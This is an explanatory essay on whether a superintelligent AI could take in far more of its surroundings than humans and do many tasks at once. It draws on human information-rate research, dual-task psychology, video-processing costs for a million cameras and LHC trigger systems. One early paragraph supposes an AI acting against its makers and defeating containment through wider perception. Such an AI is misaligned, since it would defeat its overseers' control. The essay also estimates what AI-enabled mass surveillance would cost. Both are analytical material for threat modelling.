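# Could a superintelligence perceive far more than humans and do many tasks at once?

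## What exactly is being claimed?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Most discussion of such systems concerns how well they would reason, but some concerns how much they could handle at one moment. Since at least 2002, writers on AI risk have suggested that a machine mind could take in far more of its surroundings than a person, attend to many things at once, run many tasks in parallel and forget nothing. They have mostly asserted this in passing, usually in a line or two of a longer list of advantages that computers might have over brains, such as faster components and easy copying.

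It runs together five claims:

- *Wider intake*: the system takes in more of its surroundings per second than a person does, through more sensors or through senses that people lack.
- *Deeper inference*: the system works out more than a person would from the same data.
- *Attention to many things at once*: the system follows many objects or streams without neglecting any of them.
- *Many tasks at once*: the system carries on several different pieces of work together, and each goes as well as it would alone.
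- *Complete recall*: the system can later retrieve whatever it has taken in, accurately and when it matters.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. A room full of security recorders takes in a wide range of input and keeps everything, but it infers nothing. Sherlock Holmes has ordinary eyes but infers more from what he sees, such as a visitor's trade from his hands. The third and fourth claims are also independent, though they look alike. Watching thirty doors for an intruder is one task with many objects, while drafting a contract and steering a truck are two tasks with different rules. Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for the others. For example, a company may hold ten years of footage but have no system that can find the few relevant seconds in it.

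### Why the claim enters threat models

A threat model describes what an adversary can do, so that a defender can decide what to guard against. Many threat models rest on the unstated assumption that the adversary is a person or a team of people who can look at only a few things at a time and will forget most of them.

In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier describes a case where the assumption has mattered a lot. He separates surveillance (where someone went, whom they met, what they bought) from spying (what they said). Phones and credit cards made mass surveillance easy years ago because they log such things automatically. Spying still required a person to listen to the recordings and make sense of them. Schneier expects AI to remove that limit by summarising and sorting millions of conversations. He grants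 that the tools miss important things and get others wrong, but so do people, who can't be copied by the million. In terms of the five claims, microphones already supplied much of the intake, while inference and attention were scarce.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar point when explaining why the company would not supply its models for mass domestic surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) notes that the US government can already buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. Without any new sensors, powerful AI could read all of these individually harmless records and assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale".

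Schneier and Amodei both have human users of AI in mind. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that acts against its makers' wishes, since a plan to contain it may depend on the system overlooking one camera or forgetting one remark. This reasoning doesn't settle whether such an advantage would decide the conflict.

### Bits, rates and the way a model reads

A bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. The result of a fair coin toss gives one bit. Learning which of eight equally likely boxes holds a prize gives three, because three yes-or-no questions, each halving the options, will find it. In general, an outcome with probability *p* gives log₂(1/*p*) bits, so less likely outcomes give more information.

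Two rates matter here. The intake rate is how many bits per second a system's sensors deliver. Throughput is how many bits per second the system turns into distinct judgements or actions. An ordinary high-definition camera, at 30 frames a second and 24 bits per pixel, delivers about 1.5 billion raw bits per second. A guard who watches the picture and decides once a second whether to raise the alarm produces at most one bit per second. The gap isn't a defect. Most pixels repeat what the previous frame showed, and the guard's job is to discard nearly everything. But it does mean that a large intake figure, taken alone, tells us little about how much a system perceives in any useful sense. (People have a very wide gap of their own.)

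The other distinction is between serial and parallel work. A serial task is one whose steps each need the result of the step before, as in long division. Searching a thousand photographs for a face is the opposite case, since a thousand searchers can take one each. Most real jobs mix the two, and the mixture limits what extra hardware can do. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, states the limit with Amdahl's law: if a fraction *f* of a job can run in parallel, then *n* processors finish it

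1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

times as fast as one. If nine tenths of the job is parallel, a thousand processors give a speed-up of 9.9, and no number of processors can give more than 10. Sotala also reports the standard reply, from the computer scientist John Gustafson: in practice people spend extra processors on bigger problems, where the parallel part grows and the serial part stays the same size. The answer arrives no sooner but has more detail in it.

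Current AI models combine both sorts of work. The core of a model is its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the weights start out random, and an automatic training procedure adjusts each one slightly, billions of times over, toward values that make the right output more likely. The finished weights hold what the model has learned. A company can load the same weights onto many machines, and each running copy is called an instance.

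A model receives its input as tokens, units such as a word fragment or an image patch. Its context window is the span of tokens it can use at once. An operation called attention, which only loosely resembles human attention, weights earlier tokens by relevance and combines what they contain. After many rounds of this, the model produces a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the window, and the process repeats. Reading is largely parallel because the hardware can process all the tokens of a prompt together, while writing is serial because each new token depends on the last. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a window of one million tokens for the model, which came out in September 2026. That is about 2,500 pages, by Anthropic's conversion of 200,000 tokens to about 500 pages.

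### What the lists of advantages contain

The fullest list, with five hardware and five software entries, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list.

| Advantage | Bostrom's ground for it | Part of the claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of elements | Neurons peak near 200 cycles a second, microprocessors near 2 billion | Many tasks, by taking quick turns |
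| Internal communication | Nerve signals travel at 120 m/s or less, optical signals at the speed of light | Attention, if one mind can span more hardware |
| Number of elements | A skull limits neurons; computers can fill warehouses | Attention, many tasks |
| Storage capacity | People hold four or five chunks in working memory | Recall, attention |
| Reliability, lifespan, sensors | Transistors err less and do not tire; designers can add sensors | Wider intake |
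| Editability | Software is easier to experiment on than neurons | None directly |
| Duplicability | Copies can fill whatever hardware exists | Many tasks |
| Goal coordination | Identical copies can share one purpose | Many tasks |
| Memory sharing | Copies can swap data files | Recall |
| New modules, modalities and algorithms | Vision feels easy because the brain has dedicated machinery for it | Deeper inference, wider intake |

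Bostrom mentions sensors in one sentence, where he says that "adding millions of sensors" could increase the flow of data into a machine. That is surely right, but he does not discuss what would turn the data into judgements.

An older idea about senses comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI risk. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002) describes a sensory modality as including the machinery that turns raw data into perceived features, and says a designer could build one for a domain that played no part in human evolution. The main example is computer code, which programmers reason about slowly and abstractly because they have no sense for it. Sotala compares such a sense to human color vision, which registers a blue object as blue under both yellow and red light. A "codic cortex" would likewise register two differently written programs for the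 same sequence of numbers as the same thing. This is mostly a claim about deeper inference, since the programmer and the machine read the same text. Sotala calls the wider idea of designing such senses speculative, and neither writer estimates how much one would add.

Bostrom warns that comparing human working memory with a computer's memory chips would be misleading, but he calls it "clear" that better hardware will make larger working memories possible. *The Problem*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, is blunter. It says that computers' working memory and storage can both be "vastly larger" than the brain's. The storage claim is easy to support, since Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain holds about a billion bits, which would fit on any phone. The claim about working memory is harder to support. Working memory means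 the few items that a mind or model can hold ready and use correctly at one moment. A bigger disk does not obviously enlarge it, and neither text explains how better hardware would.

Sotala comes closest to an argument about parallel work, reasoning that because the brain is massively parallel, general intelligence must involve some highly parallel algorithms. Extra parallel hardware might then act as "something like a greater working memory", allowing more trains of thought at once and more considerations in each decision. The evidence is that brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. That is suggestive, but the human brain is far larger than a rat's and still holds only Bostrom's four or five chunks in working memory, so size alone seems to increase working memory rather little.

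The remaining lists cover the subject more briefly. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) covers computing resources, communication speed, serial depth, copying, editing, coordination and rationality, but not senses. An earlier popular piece, *Plenty of Room Above Us* from Facing the Intelligence Explosion, briefly mentions that machines could far outdo human memory tricks. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) emphasizes speed and copying. In the book's online supplement, the page *How smart could a superintelligence get?* mentions minds that never sleep, copy themselves and "trade experiences", but it doesn't discuss perception.

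The book's fictional AI, Sable, goes further. It has a lasting memory and performs better the more machines it runs on, with 200,000 processors working like brains that share what they learn. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes by video makers who retold the story, lists this kind of parallel thinking among capabilities that today's most powerful models lack. In their retelling, Sable runs as separate copies instead.

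In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky also gives a caution that applies to most of these lists. Ordinary programs do not get bored, or lose their place when short-term memory overflows, but these advantages "will not necessarily carry over to real AI", which Yudkowsky thought would be no more a computer program than a human is a cell. Later writers have tended to think the advantages will carry over. MIRI argues that there is no reason to expect them to vanish once AI matches the breadth of human abilities. That seems fair for speed. For memory and parallel work, it depends on whether a trained network has the advantages of the hardware it runs on, which experiments on real networks can test. Sotala leaves the question open, noting that even the gain from parallel power depends partly on how easily designers can understand and modify a digital mind.

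### Permitted, achieved, useful

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing what physics permits with what a given design achieves, or with which abilities would be useful to have. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book is about what physics permits. It argues that even if one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in sequence, existing chips could still do the equivalent of human thinking 10,000 times faster. The supplement presents this as a bound on what is possible, and the argument works well for that purpose, but it doesn't show what any particular system does.

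The context window shows how far a design can fall short of what its hardware allows. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes the window as the model's "working memory". The software keeps earlier turns of a conversation in full as the window fills, but the same documentation warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows. Nothing in physics requires that, and a better design might fix it, though that design still has to be found.

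How much these abilities would help depends on the task. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of finding one fact on the internet quickly. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would be only a bit quicker than one. Some futures also stay hard to predict however much a system has observed. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, which draws on research into human expertise, accepts that prediction has real limits but concludes that in practice they put little meaningful limit on what AI could do. That conclusion is about AI's capabilities as a whole, so it leaves open how much of the gain would come from perceiving more and how much from thinking better about what humans can already perceive.

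## How much of their surroundings do people take in?

To judge whether a machine could perceive far more than a person, we need an estimate of how much a person perceives. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a widely discussed review article in the journal *Neuron*, estimates that human senses gather about a billion bits per second and that human behavior uses about ten.

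### Ten bits per second

Take a typist copying a handwritten page. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or 10 keystrokes a second at five characters a word. It would be a mistake to treat each keystroke as a free choice among all the keys, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that a character of English carries only about 1 bit. The typist's throughput is therefore

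2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

Typists rely on this predictability, since they slow down sharply when copying random characters. Most people also type well below the expert's rate. The New York Times (2024) cites a Finnish study in which 168,000 volunteers averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second, so 10 bits per second is closer to a skilled person's maximum than to an average.

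Slow fingers might be what limits the typist, so Zheng and Meister also looked at feats that separate perceiving from moving. In the memory sport Speed Cards, contestants study a shuffled deck and later reproduce its order. A deck has 52! possible orders, about 2²²⁶, so learning which one is in front of you gives 226 bits. The 2018 record holder studied the deck for 12.74 seconds:

226 bits / 12.74 s ≈ 17.7 bits/s.

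Recall did not begin until five minutes after the deck first appeared, so hand speed had no effect on the result. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded take in information at a similar rate. One champion took in the cube's 65 bits during 5.5 seconds of inspection, or 11.8 bits per second, then solved it in about seven seconds. If hand speed were the bottleneck, solving would take much longer than inspection.

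The general method starts from the entropy of a person's possible actions *a* in the next second,

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

which measures how unsure an observer is about what the person will do. Zheng and Meister then subtract H(A|C), the uncertainty that remains when the observer knows the whole context *C*, including the task. The difference is the part of the behavior that matters to the task. A keystroke lasting 92 milliseconds instead of 91 is a slightly different movement but the same letter, so it adds nothing. For a typist who makes no errors, H(A|C) is zero.

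Their table of results runs from about 5 to 50 bits per second. These are some of the entries:

| Activity | Bits per second | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits | 4.9 | 1,467 digits in five minutes of study |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 | Two to ten lights, flashing in random order |
| Typing English | 10 | 120 words a minute |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds |
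| Listening to English | about 13 | 160 words a minute |
| Memorizing a deck of cards | 17.7 | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds |
| Reading English | 28–45 | Seven to nine letters per glance |
| Speaking | 39 | Recordings in 17 languages |
| Recognizing drawings | 30–50 | Half a second's look at 16 drawings |

The highest entries are also the least certain. The speech figure still includes much of the redundancy of language, as Zheng and Meister acknowledge. In the drawing study, most viewers could name two of the 16 objects, which comes to 20 bits if each is one of 1,000 familiar nouns. But the rate divides those bits by only the half second the drawings were visible, leaving out the time people took to name them. "Ten bits per second" is best read as the rough center of a range that spans a factor of ten.

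The rate may not be constant either. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (Lam and Zénon, 2021) studied people whose movements had to follow a changing visual input. It separated the predictable part of the movement from the corrections people made when the input surprised them, and found that the corrections carried more information as the task got harder. This suggests that people put in more effort when a task demands it, but not that anyone can reach thousands of bits per second.

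### A billion bits in

The intake figure comes from the cone cells of the eye, which handle nearly all daylight vision. A cone signals the light it receives through a voltage that varies over about 100 millivolts, with about 1 millivolt of random noise, so it has about 100 distinguishable levels. The signal can change about 20 times a second. Shannon's formula for a noisy channel then gives each cone a capacity of

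log₂(100²) × 20 ≈ 270 bits/s.

The roughly 6 million cones in one eye can together deliver about 1.6 billion bits per second, close to the raw output of an ordinary high-definition camera. Zheng and Meister round this to 10⁹ and divide it by a throughput of 10 bits per second to get a ratio of 10⁸, which they call the sifting number. This means the eye could have delivered a hundred million bits for every bit that guides the typist's fingers.

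The 270 bits per second is a cone's capacity, which it reaches only in bright light that varies quickly over the whole range. Someone looking at a plain wall gets far less. The total for the eye also drops when the signal leaves it. About a million nerve fibers carry the signal to the brain, and at 50 spikes a second and 2 bits a spike, they can transmit at most 100 million bits per second. Other estimates are lower. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes recordings from guinea pig retinas that scale up to about 10 million bits per second for a human eye. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* cites 4.3 million for the visual system.

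People discard between several hundred thousand and a hundred million bits for each one they use, depending on where one measures. Even the lower figure is enormous, and it would remain so if the throughput were 50 bits per second instead of 10.

People see fine detail only at the center of their gaze. Anyone can check this by staring at one letter on a page and trying to read the words a few centimeters away. Yet a scene seems sharp and colorful all the way to its edges, which is largely an illusion that psychologists call subjective inflation. People rarely notice because whenever they wonder about some part of the scene, they look at it and find the detail there.

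### One thing at a time

People can also miss things that are in plain view. *Gorillas in Our Midst* (1999), by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, is the best-known demonstration of this inattentional blindness. In the study, 192 people watched a short video of two teams passing basketballs and counted one team's passes. Partway through, a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the game for about five seconds. Across all versions of the video, 46 percent of viewers failed to notice. The intruder was large and close to the players they were watching, so the information was lost after their eyes had taken it in, and sharper eyesight would probably not have helped.

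Hearing has a similar limit. A guest at a crowded party can follow one conversation through the noise, but not all of them. The early stages of hearing work in parallel, processing many frequencies at once and comparing when sounds reach each ear. But Zheng and Meister cite evidence that the brain selects one speaker before it divides the sound into words.

The clearest evidence that some central part of the mind handles one thing at a time comes from experiments in which people do two quick tasks together. *Dynamic, continuous multitasking training leads to task-specific improvements but does not transfer* uses a typical design. Participants learn which key to press for each of four symbols and each of four tones. Then a symbol appears, a tone follows 200 or 1,000 milliseconds later, and participants must respond to both as fast as they can.

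When the tone comes soon after the symbol, people usually respond to the tone more slowly, often by several hundred milliseconds. Their response to the symbol often hardly changes. Psychologists call this the psychological refractory period, and the American psychologist Charles Telford seems to have demonstrated it first, in 1931. *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (Pashler, 1994) reviewed the research that followed. When the gap between the signals is short, cutting it by a further 100 milliseconds often delays the response to the tone by close to another 100 milliseconds, as if the brain had to finish with the symbol before dealing with the tone.

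In a classic 1967 study, Paul Bertelson tested whether people respond late to a second signal because they can't predict when it will arrive. He used two lights, each beside a key, and people used one hand for each key. They were substantially slower on the later light even when the gap between the lights stayed the same throughout a block of trials, so unpredictable timing doesn't fully explain the delay. The delay also appears when one task uses sight and the other hearing, or when people answer one aloud and the other with a foot, so the conflict is unlikely to lie in the eyes or the hands.

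Pashler's explanation is that people choose responses one at a time, while the perception before this bottleneck and the movement after it can mostly overlap. He compares it to a bank with one teller, where any extra time one customer takes delays the next by the same amount. Practice does not always remove the bottleneck. In *Central interference in driving* (Levy, Pashler and Boer, 2006), forty students drove a simulator and braked when the car ahead showed its brake lights. They also reported how many times a light or sound had occurred. The less time there was between the two tasks, the later the students braked. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about three more meters for every extra tenth of a second.

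Some researchers doubt that the bottleneck is built in. Meyer and Kieras (1997), in *A computational theory of executive cognitive processes and multiple-task performance*, fitted computer models to this kind of data and concluded that people can apply separate sets of rules for different tasks at the same time. On such views, the delay is at least partly a strategy, since people may hold back one response to avoid mixing up the two. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* still treats the question as open. The answer matters for machines because a strategy for avoiding mix-ups would help any system whose tasks can corrupt each other, however much hardware it had.

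Working memory is also limited. The psychologist George Miller put its capacity at seven items, plus or minus two, a figure that *Artificial Stupidity* repeats. Later work, notably by Nelson Cowan, lowered this to about four when people can't rehearse or group the items. Grouping makes a large difference because an item can be a "chunk" of any size. A chess master remembers a board as a few familiar formations, where a beginner sees two dozen separate pieces. *A common short-term memory retrieval rate may describe many cognitive procedures* reviews experiments in which each extra item held in memory slowed a quick response by about 46 milliseconds.

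### Does walking count?

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski raised the main objection to the ten-bit figure in a 2025 comment in *Nature Neuroscience*. As Xie and Alanwar summarize it, the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system and, on this view, accounts for most of a person's information throughput. For example, someone crossing rocky ground constantly adjusts dozens of muscles to stay upright without deciding to.

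I think the objection succeeds against the claim that human behavior as a whole runs at 10 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister count a movement only when it changes the outcome of a chosen task, such as typing or memorizing cards. If the task were staying upright on rocks, many small corrections would count. It is unclear how many bits they would add, because that depends on which corrections are necessary and which are noise.

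The limit on deliberate thought still holds. Sauerbrei told The New York Times that including standing and walking would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but called the argument about conscious tasks and memories "pretty airtight". Following several conversations, watching many screens and planning several operations are all deliberate tasks, so the human baseline for them stays low. Ten bits per second would be the wrong baseline for comparing bodily control, such as a robot's balance with a gymnast's.

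### Why so slow?

Poor neural hardware is unlikely to explain why people process information so slowly. A single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second, the same rate that Zheng and Meister estimate for a whole person. The image-recognition network AlexNet uses 650,000 artificial neurons to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, extracting about 10 bits from each photograph. That many real neurons would fit into a few square millimeters of cortex, so the cortex seems to have room for many such networks side by side. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister criticizes psychologists' frequent claim that tasks compete for limited mental resources, calling it "almost comically unspecific" about what the resource is.

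Zheng and Meister's evolutionary explanation is that brains began as devices for steering one body. An early sea creature following a smell toward food was in one place and could swim in one direction, so it didn't need to work out several routes from several places at once. Humans may have reused this machinery for thinking, moving between ideas as if they were places. One hint is that memory champions memorize digits by imagining a walk and leaving items along the route. Our ancestors also lived where events were slow enough for them to get by on 10 bits per second. Roads suit the same pace, though Zheng and Meister expect engineers to rebuild them for faster machines one day.

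In a related view, often called "selection for action", the narrowness serves a purpose. A person who reaches for two apples with one hand gets neither, so something has to pick one action and suppress the rest. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, adds that a slow stream of choices can still produce rich behavior. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides only a few times a second which face to turn. Trained movements, the sense of touch and the mechanics of the cube handle the rest, and none of that detail is counted in the ten bits. Jiang also notes that mammal brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution while their electrical rhythms kept much the same timing, possibly because muscles set the pace.

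This explains why people *do* one thing at a time better than why they *think* about one thing at a time. Chess grandmasters examine candidate moves one after another, although they play only one and would gain a great deal from examining them all together. Similarly, following a hundred conversations wouldn't require speaking in all of them at once. Zheng and Meister therefore call our restriction to one conversation a bug. We could have evolved this limit because the machinery for choosing actions was already there, but that is a guess, and it doesn't identify the circuit responsible.

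One tentative idea is that the brain's billions of central neurons are there to reroute information quickly as people switch tasks. Making tea takes about 45 brief subtasks, and a driver constantly switches between the road, the mirrors and the dashboard. Each switch calls for a different ten bits from the senses. Nobody has tested this idea properly, since most experiments have people or animals repeat one simple task. Another theory, which researchers can test on artificial networks, is that people struggle to do several tasks at once because the tasks share internal codes.

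Whether an AI would have the same limit depends on which explanation is right. If the limit comes from steering one body, there is no obvious reason to expect it in a system that controls many machines, or none. If it comes from the difficulty of routing information or keeping tasks apart, an artificial mind could have it too.

### What a lifetime leaves behind

The low throughput also suggests that human memory is surprisingly small. Older estimates of the brain's capacity vary enormously. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes Alan Turing's range of 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. Zheng and Meister get an upper bound by counting synapses. The brain has about 10¹⁴ of them, and if each stores about 5 bits in its strength, the total is 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or roughly 50 terabytes.

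They then ask how much could ever get in. Suppose someone learned at 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years:

10 bits/s × 3.15 × 10⁹ s ≈ 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under 4 gigabytes.

At the card champion's 17.7 bits per second, a person would learn about 7 gigabytes in a lifetime. The human genome adds at most 0.8 gigabytes. Even on these generous assumptions, everything a person learns would fit on a cheap memory stick, and a person's synapses could store about 10,000 times as much.

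Stories of photographic memory don't raise the estimate much. One artist draws whole cities after a helicopter flight, but the drawings don't get every building right. Even if they were fully accurate, drawing 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 possible styles, would require remembering about 10,000 bits, or about 4 bits per second over a 45-minute flight.

A weak point in Zheng and Meister's estimate of human learning is that the eyes might train the visual system all day without our noticing. They reply with an experiment on kittens that grew up seeing only near-vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Narrowing the range of angles from 180 degrees to 40 conveys only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. That shows how little information one change in what the eyes see can carry, but a child also learns what faces, liquids and falling objects look like, which is harder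 to quantify. Xie and Alanwar report a calculation by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a four-year-old has already taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes. If even a thousandth of one percent of that left a lasting trace, it would come to 10 gigabytes, more than Zheng and Meister allow for a century of learning.

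## How much could a machine take in, and what does a wider view gain it?

Bostrom suggested adding millions of sensors to a machine mind but did not estimate the cost. Cameras are a good basis for an estimate because they are cheap and AI companies publish their prices for processing video.

### A million cameras

Suppose each camera sends compressed video at 5 megabits per second. A million of them deliver

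10⁶ cameras × 5 × 10⁶ bits/s = 5 × 10¹² bits/s,

or 5 terabits per second. That is about 5,000 times what Zheng and Meister estimate for the human senses. The real gap is wider still, since the raw output of a high-definition camera is about 300 times larger than its compressed video. So a machine can easily have a much higher intake rate than a person, and the harder question is what it costs to make sense of the pictures.

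A model reads video as tokens. In the current Gemini models, according to Google's *Media resolution*, a video frame takes up to 70 tokens by default and 280 at high resolution, which the company recommends for dense text and small details. At 250 tokens per frame and one frame per second from each camera, the model must read

10⁶ cameras × 1 frame/s × 250 tokens/frame = 250 million tokens/s.

The cheapest model for this on Google Cloud's price list, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, costs $0.25 per million tokens of video. That comes to $62.50 a second, or about $2 billion a year. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have cost $4 per million tokens since December 1, 2026, which comes to $1,000 a second, or $31.5 billion a year. Processing one camera's video would cost about $2,000 a year with Flash-Lite and $31,500 with either of the other two. Using the default resolution would cut these costs by almost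 three quarters.

Several things could push the cost up again. The prices above cover only reading, and Google Cloud charges five or six times as much for each token a model writes, including its reasoning. If the cheap model reasoned for 100 tokens about every frame, that would add $150 a second, more than twice the cost of reading. The model would also need to consult earlier frames. To detect that someone has been waiting by a door for a minute, it has to read the previous 59 frames along with the new one. Google Cloud bills recently read tokens at a tenth of the usual rate for this model, so the reading cost would rise to 1 + 59 × 0.1 = 6.9 times the original. A higher frame rate would add to the cost too, and one frame per second is slow enough that a car at 65 miles an hour travels 29 meters between frames.

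Enough computers already exist for the basic version, in which AI watches a million cameras. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, processes nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for developers who use its models in their own software. The cameras would need 15 billion, just under half of that. A year earlier, Alphabet processed 7 billion a minute for developers, about half of what the cameras would need. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) put the total across all the company's products at over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, about five times what the cameras would need. A large company or a government could therefore run such a system today, though the cost would be hard to hide.

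No single instance could view all the network's cameras at once. A context window of a million tokens holds one frame from each of 4,000 cameras, so covering the whole network at one moment would fill 250 windows. An instance watching one street would have no information about the next unless another part of the system sent it.

### Choosing what to read

Most frames from a security camera show an empty corridor or an unchanged parking lot. A motion detector costs almost nothing to run, and if it passes on only 1 percent of frames, the cheap model's bill falls from $2 billion a year to $20 million. The cheap model can then act as a filter itself, by sending anything suspicious to a stronger one. The cost per second becomes

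N × k × f₁ × (p₁ + f₂ × p₂),

where N is the number of frames per second, k is the number of tokens per frame, f₁ is the share of frames that pass the motion detector, and f₂ is the share of those that the cheap model passes on. The prices per token of the cheap and the strong model are p₁ and p₂.

| Arrangement | Cost per second | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model reads every frame | $1,000 | $31.5 billion |
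| Cheap model reads every frame | $62.50 | $2 billion |
| Cheap model reads the 1% of frames with motion | $0.63 | $20 million |
| As above, and strong model reads 1% of those | $0.73 | $23 million |

The 1 percent figures are only illustrations, but they show that cost depends heavily on selection. Having the strong model read everything would cost almost 1,400 times as much as the last arrangement, even though that arrangement also includes the strong model.

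The saving comes with a risk, because the strong model can't correct a mistake about a frame it never receives. If the motion detector catches 95 percent of important events, and the weaker model recognizes 90 percent of those, the strong model receives at most 86 percent of the important events, however capable it is. A motion detector would also miss a van that was already parked in the wrong place when the system started.

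False alarms also add up. In this example, the strong model would receive 8.6 million frames a day. If it wrongly flagged one frame in 10,000, someone would have to deal with 864 false alarms daily. A system with a wider view therefore needs a lower error rate to make the same number of mistakes.

A model can also select some of its own input, much as people do when they look around a room. In September 2026 Google introduced a feature that lets Gemini decide which parts of a video to watch, at what speed, and whether to use the pictures, the sound or the transcript. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) reports up to 88 percent fewer tokens, up to 66 percent lower costs and up to 7 percent better accuracy than reading the video at a fixed rate. The accuracy may have improved because the model could replay important seconds at a higher frame rate.

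Looking selectively is fairly safe when the whole recording stays on disk, because the model can go back if its first guess was wrong. Keeping everything from the million cameras would take 54 petabytes a day, so their owner might store it for a week but probably not for a decade. Some machines produce data so fast that their operators can't store most of it even for a second.

### A detector that discards almost everything

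The Large Hadron Collider is a particle accelerator at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. It sends bunches of protons around a ring in opposite directions, and inside each detector the bunches can cross every 25 nanoseconds, or 40 million times a second. Recording every crossing in full would mean writing up to 40 terabytes a second, according to *Summary of the trigger systems of the Large Hadron Collider experiments* (SMARTHEP Network, 2024). That is 64 times the output of the million cameras. A system called the trigger selects which data to keep, about 1 gigabyte a second in a typical experiment.

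At CMS, one of the two general-purpose detectors, the trigger works in two stages. Custom electronics make the first selection within about 4 microseconds, using only coarse readings of the particles' energy and of muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron. The electronics pass roughly 100,000 events a second to ordinary processors, which reconstruct them in more detail and select again. *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in the CMS high-level trigger*, a CMS paper from 2026, gives the rates for recent years. About 30 million crossings a second actually occur, because not every slot in the beams holds protons, and the experiment keeps a few thousand of them, around one in ten thousand, for its main data sets.

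Four microseconds is 160 times the gap between crossings, so the electronics work like an assembly line, with about 160 crossings in progress at once, each at a different step. The detector temporarily stores their full readings in the meantime. The first stage therefore makes decisions very often but has little time and information for each one. This is the same trade-off as with the motion detector and the models, except that here the rejected data are permanently lost.

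A poor first filter can cancel out the benefit of sensing more. LHCb, another detector at the collider, used to have a first stage that applied simple rules about momentum and passed on at most a million events a second. As the beams grew more intense, the detector saw more collisions, but for several kinds of particle decay the number of useful events leaving the trigger leveled off. The LHCb team removed that stage, so the experiment now reads out every crossing, and graphics processors partly reconstruct each one before anything is thrown away. According to the SMARTHEP Network, this suits LHCb because its events are smaller than those at CMS.

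Any such filter does worst with events its designers did not expect. *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025) explains that triggers for a known process are very good at finding that process and useless for much else. More general triggers accept anything with enough momentum, but the threshold has to be high to keep the data rate down, so they miss new physics that involves low-energy particles. The collider could therefore have been producing an unknown particle for years while the trigger deleted all the data on it.

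CMS has added two neural networks to the first stage to reduce this risk. Both use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild it. After training on randomly chosen collisions, an autoencoder rebuilds ordinary events well and strange ones badly, so a large error suggests an unusual event. One of the networks, CICADA, is too slow for the time available, so a much smaller network learned to predict its score directly. Vami (2026), in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, reports that the two systems selected more than four billion events in 2024. Well-known particles such as the Z boson stand out clearly among the events one system selected, which suggests that it tends to select collisions physicists would find interesting, although it was not trained to look for anything specific.

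Vami also describes a related search through events that CMS had already recorded, which shows the drawback of this generality. Physicists added simulated signals to simulated data and compared five anomaly-detection methods with more conventional ones. All five were more sensitive than a search that applied no special selection, but less sensitive than one designed for the exact signal. A conventional filter for two-pronged particle jets helped to find two-prong signals, but did much worse than no filter for three-prong signals. When the physicists ran the five methods on real data, they found no convincing deviation from known physics.

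*DECADE* (2025) notes that anomaly detectors tend to favor high-momentum events and often miss lower-momentum anomalies, and it proposes a correction. A detector still depends on some measure of what counts as unusual, and events that produce a new particle might not differ from ordinary ones on that measure.

The risk of filtering out the wrong thing is probably greater for a machine watching people than it is at the collider. Physicists have a very good theory of ordinary collisions, and they don't have to worry about particles evading the filter on purpose. People can do this, as when a burglar who knows how a motion detector works walks slowly to avoid triggering it.

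### StarCraft with and without a camera

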